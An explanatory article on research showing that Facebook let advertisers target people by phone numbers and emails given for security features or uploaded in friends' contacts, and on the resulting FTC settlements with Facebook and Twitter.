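Venkatadri and colleagues used their audience-count test to find out where Facebook got the contact details that advertisers could target. They released the study in 2018, and it appeared in the first 2019 issue of the journal *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*.

The researchers wanted to know whether advertisers could also reach people through phone numbers that weren't on their profiles, either because people had supplied them for another purpose or because someone else had supplied them.

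### Seven ways to give Facebook a number

The researchers bought SIM cards from several mobile operators and discarded those whose numbers were already targetable. They also used email addresses of their own that they had never given Facebook. They supplied each number or address in only one way, which let Facebook connect it to the account of one of the three authors who were active users. They reset the phone to factory settings before inserting each new SIM card so that nothing left from one test could affect the next.

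They then checked every day for a month whether the number or address had become targetable. If it had, they paid for an ad aimed at it and scrolled through the author's Facebook pages looking for the ad.

Two of the seven sources they tested were security features, two-factor authentication (2FA) and login alerts. 2FA asks users for a second proof besides the password, often a code that Facebook texts them. Login alerts warn users when someone signs in to their account from a new device. Another source was contact syncing, in which a user uploads their phone's address book to Facebook.

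| Source | Detail tested | When it became targetable | Did the confirming ad arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's profile, verified | Phone and email | Within 6 days | No |
| Messenger, Facebook's messaging app | Phone | After 9 days | No |
| Login alerts | Phone and email | After 17 days | Yes, for the phone number |
| 2FA | Phone | After 22 days | Yes |
| A friend's synced contacts | Phone | After 36 days at most | Yes |
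| WhatsApp, which Facebook owned | Phone | Not within a month | No ad run |
| A list uploaded by an advertiser | Email | Not within a month | No ad run |

To test synced contacts, the researchers created an address book entry containing one researcher's full name and email address, which Facebook already had, and a phone number it did not have. They installed Messenger on the phone and let it upload the entry. Facebook evidently recognised the researcher and attached the new number to their account, because advertisers could use it to reach them within 36 days. The delay may have been shorter, because there was a short gap in the daily checks.

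The number had never belonged to that author. It did not appear on their profile or in the copy of their data that Facebook let them download, so an ordinary user could not have discovered the mistake. Facebook seems to have been stricter about numbers that users entered themselves. When the researchers added a phone number and an email address to a profile but did not confirm them, neither became targetable within a month.

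Privacy settings did not help. Users could choose who saw a number on their profile and who could use it to look them up. For the profile test, the researchers left both settings at their loosest. For all the others they chose the strictest options, "only me" and "friends", and advertisers could still use the numbers. (In the paper's abstract, the researchers describe all their findings as holding under the strictest settings, which overlooks the profile test.)

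### How far the results go

The confirming ads are the most direct evidence, because they show that an advertiser could reach a particular person through a particular number. They arrived for numbers from the three most surprising sources: 2FA, login alerts and synced contacts. Even for these numbers, fewer than half of the different ads aimed at each one appeared, although the researchers bid four times Facebook's suggested price. The absence of ads for the profile and Messenger numbers is therefore weak evidence against the results for those numbers, which rest on the counts alone.

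The researchers tested each source with only one or two contact details, usually on one account. A positive result shows that Facebook could use details from that source, but not that it always did. The researchers also measured each waiting time only once, so the times do not show that Facebook generally processed 2FA numbers more slowly than Messenger numbers.

The negative results are less certain. The researchers tested WhatsApp in only one way, by installing it with a new number on a phone where an author was already logged in to Facebook. WhatsApp's terms allowed Facebook to use WhatsApp information for ads, and Facebook might have done so in other circumstances. A month may also have been too short a wait, since the synced number could have taken as long as 36 days to become available for ad targeting.

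For the advertiser test, the researchers uploaded one record containing two email addresses, only one of which Facebook already knew. Facebook could have recognised the user from the known address and linked the new one to the same account. It could have stored the new address's hash and matched it to later lists without reading the address itself. The new address did not become targetable, but Venkatadri and colleagues point out that Facebook might wait until several records agree before accepting such a link. They did not try the same test with a phone number.

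### An ad for an office landline

In 2017, before the study came out, the journalist Kashmir Hill asked Facebook's press team whether the company used "shadow contact information" for ads. This is her term for contact details that Facebook holds about people who did not put them on their profiles, mostly taken from other people's address books. The press team said Facebook did not use this information for ads.

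In September 2018 she tested that answer on Mislove, as she describes in Gizmodo's *Facebook Is Giving Advertisers Access to Your Shadow Contact Information*. She aimed an ad at his office landline number, which he had never given to Facebook, and he saw the ad within hours.

The researchers had already uploaded hundreds of Northeastern University landline numbers. Staff were unlikely to have added these numbers to their own accounts, but colleagues and students might well have saved them in their phones. Advertisers could target many of the numbers, and an ad aimed at the list reached Mislove.

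The researchers staged the address book in their main experiment, whereas the landline tests used a number that Facebook had acquired through ordinary use. The tests could not show where Facebook had found Mislove's number, but a Facebook spokesperson told Hill that someone else had probably uploaded it with their contacts.

Facebook did not dispute the study's findings. It told Hill that its data policy described the information it used for ads, and that people could control their ads through their ad preferences. But the Ad Preferences page listed the advertisers that had uploaded a user's details without showing which phone number or email address they had used, as was also true of the ad explanations. Users could block advertisers one at a time, which would have been slow for Hill, who had more than 300 on her list.

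The spokesperson said of synced contacts, "People own their address books." Facebook argued that showing someone the numbers their friends had uploaded would violate the friends' privacy. That argument supports keeping an address book confidential, but it doesn't justify using its contents for advertising. Facebook could have protected both the friend and the person in the address book by neither disclosing the numbers nor using them to target ads. Facebook gave a different reason to Rob Blackie, a UK resident who had spent months asking for the shadow contact information it held about him, telling him that the matter involved "confidential" algorithms.

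Facebook also said that people who objected to the use of their 2FA numbers could set up 2FA without a phone number, which had been possible for only four months. Fleishman (2018), in *Facebook Can Target Your Phone Number for Ads*, explained how to remove a number from the security settings, but warned that advertisers could still use it if a friend had uploaded it with their contacts. Facebook had no setting to prevent that.

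Mislove suggested that Facebook tell users which contact detail an advertiser had used to reach them. He also wanted it to show people all the data it held about them, and let them say whether each item was correct and whether advertisers could use it. That option would have let the author in the synced-contacts test reject the incorrect number. Facebook could show people such a number without naming the friend who had uploaded it, although some people might guess who it was.

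Advertisers could target ads using phone numbers they already had, but Facebook did not reveal new ones to them. Some coverage made the practice sound like a data leak. *Facebook admits phone numbers may be used to target ads* (2018), a report by the news agency AFP, described advertisers as "privy to" the security numbers.

### What users read when they signed up

According to Fleishman, a Facebook representative told the technology site TechCrunch, "We are clear about how we use the information we collect." Venkatadri and colleagues had examined the screens where people entered their phone numbers and found little to support that claim.

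Facebook did not tell people who added a phone number to their profile how it might use the number. It told those who added one for security on the website that the number would help them reset their password, "find friends, get SMS updates and more", with "and more" linked to its data policy. People who added a security number in the mobile app, or an email address for login alerts, did not get even this much information. Facebook told Messenger users that adding a number would help friends find each other and help Facebook "create a better experience for everyone".

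A user who followed the link would have found that Facebook used "the information we have about you" to choose ads. Facebook also wrote that it could use contact information uploaded by other people for any purpose listed in the policy, including advertising. So Facebook had disclosed the practice in the sense that its policy was broad enough to cover it, but a user would have had to work out that "information" included the phone number they had just entered to protect their account.

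The trade site Marketing Land asked Facebook where it made clear that it used 2FA numbers for ads. Facebook pointed to its data policy and a page about its ads, but neither specifically mentioned 2FA numbers, according to the October 2018 article *Is Facebook the only platform using 2FA for ad targeting?*, now on MarTech. Facebook added that it was reviewing how it used contact information for ads and what it told people about that use.

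### The US case against Facebook

On 24 July 2019, the Justice Department sued Facebook on behalf of the FTC, with a settlement already agreed. Five of the six counts alleged that Facebook had breached a 2012 privacy order, mostly by letting outside app developers collect data about users' friends. Count 6 concerned phone numbers that people had provided for two-factor authentication.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), Facebook asked for personal information for security features between November 2015 and March 2018 without effectively disclosing that it would also use the information for advertising. During that time, people setting up two-factor authentication on their phones saw a screen saying that Facebook needed them to "add your mobile phone to your Timeline" so that it could text them codes. Neither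 that screen nor the steps leading to it mentioned ads.

The Justice Department also described a screen that Facebook showed on its desktop website from 26 April to 20 November 2018, after the period covered by the department's summary. The screen invited people to add a number so that they could "reset your password if you ever need to, find friends, and more", which is close to the wording that Venkatadri and colleagues recorded. Facebook was still using this screen almost two months after telling journalists that it was clear with people.

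The Justice Department alleged that Facebook had led people to believe their phone numbers were for security and, in some cases, for finding friends, without adequately disclosing that it would also use them for ads. The department considered the omission important because people who knew might have decided against two-factor authentication or, after May 2018, used an authentication app instead of giving a number. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

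The settlement included a $5 billion penalty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff’s Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019), the FTC based it on about 900 million views of pages with allegedly deceptive privacy statements, treating each view as a breach of the 2012 order. That works out at about $5.56 per view. The FTC did not include the 2FA charge, Count 6, in the calculation, which alleged a breach of the FTC Act itself rather than of the order.

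The proposed order filed with the motion banned Facebook from using phone numbers for ads if users had provided them for 2FA, password recovery or login alerts. The ban applied only to numbers Facebook had obtained before the order took effect. For numbers it obtained later, Facebook had to follow a general rule against misrepresenting how it used people's information. The ban did not mention email addresses, although the researchers had found that advertisers could target users by an email address provided for login alerts.

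This ban applies only to numbers that a user provided for a security feature, so it doesn't cover synced contacts. The order also allowed Facebook to keep using a security number if it had obtained the same number separately and followed the order's other rules. On a plain reading, that could include a 2FA number that also appeared in a friend's address book.

The study came out before the lawsuit, but there is no evidence that it caused the FTC to act. Gizmodo's *FTC to Accuse Facebook of Using 2FA Numbers for Ads* (2019) linked the allegation to the study, and Benton Institute's *Facebook deceived users about the way it used phone numbers* credited journalists and academics with first identifying the misuse. Neither reported that the FTC had learned of the misuse from those journalists or academics. The Justice Department did not mention the study in its allegations about 2FA numbers.

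### When Facebook stopped

Facebook had begun to change its practice before the lawsuit. It told the campaign group Privacy International that, since April 2019, it had not used new numbers for ads if people added them directly through the 2FA settings. Facebook could still use numbers for ads if people added them elsewhere in their account and later chose them for 2FA. Privacy International said in *Facebook Must Explain What it's Doing With Your Phone Number (Update)* that it was unclear whether the change also covered numbers people had provided earlier.

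Facebook later gave Reuters a different date, saying that in June it had ended the use of 2FA numbers for advertising, according to *Facebook separates security tool from friend suggestions*, a December 2019 Reuters story in Focus Malaysia. The June change may have extended the April one to older numbers, but Facebook's statements don't make this clear. The company also planned to stop using 2FA numbers to suggest friends, as part of changes connected with the FTC settlement.

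Meta says in a notice about contact uploading that, once a user grants access, it uploads the names, phone numbers and email addresses in their address book every day, including those of people without accounts. A copy of Meta's privacy policy saved in August 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that archives company policies, still provides for this collection. It is unclear whether Meta still lets advertisers use those numbers to reach people.

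### Twitter's denial and settlement

For its October 2018 article, Marketing Land also asked Twitter, Snapchat, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Reddit whether they used 2FA numbers for ads. All five said they did not, but Twitter's answer was wrong.

A year later, Twitter (now X) announced that it might have matched advertisers' lists with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for security. The company called this an error and apologised in the notice, which is still on its help site. It said it had fixed the problem by 17 September 2019 but could not say for certain how many people were affected. Fortune (2019) reported that Twitter also declined to estimate how long the misuse had gone on.

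The US Federal Trade Commission later said that more than 140 million Twitter users provided phone numbers or email addresses from 2014 to 2019 after the company told them the information would help secure their accounts. In October 2018, during that period, Twitter denied using such information for ad targeting. It may not have known about the use at the time, since it later called it inadvertent.

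The government announced a $150 million settlement with Twitter on 25 May 2022. As at Facebook, advertisers supplied the contact details themselves, although the full headline of MPR News' *Twitter will pay a $150 million fine* (2022) referred to accusations that Twitter "improperly sold user data". Twitter was under a 2011 order not to misrepresent how it protected users' privacy, and regulators alleged that it had broken that order by using contact details provided for security to target ads. Its penalty was therefore for this practice, unlike Facebook's $5 billion penalty, and came to about a dollar for each user who had provided details.

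Twitter's privacy policy, like Facebook's, was broad enough to cover what the company did. It listed phone numbers and email addresses among the information Twitter used for purposes including security and ads. In a blog post about the case, FTC staff rejected this as a defence, writing that general claims "buried in a lengthy document" do not override the specific reason a company gives when it asks for someone's information. The same reasoning would count against a defence based on Facebook's link from the words "and more".

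The settlement required Twitter to tell users what it had done and to offer forms of 2FA that do not need a phone number. X now says it will not use 2FA phone numbers for advertising without the user's consent. It may still use a number provided at registration, depending on the user's settings.
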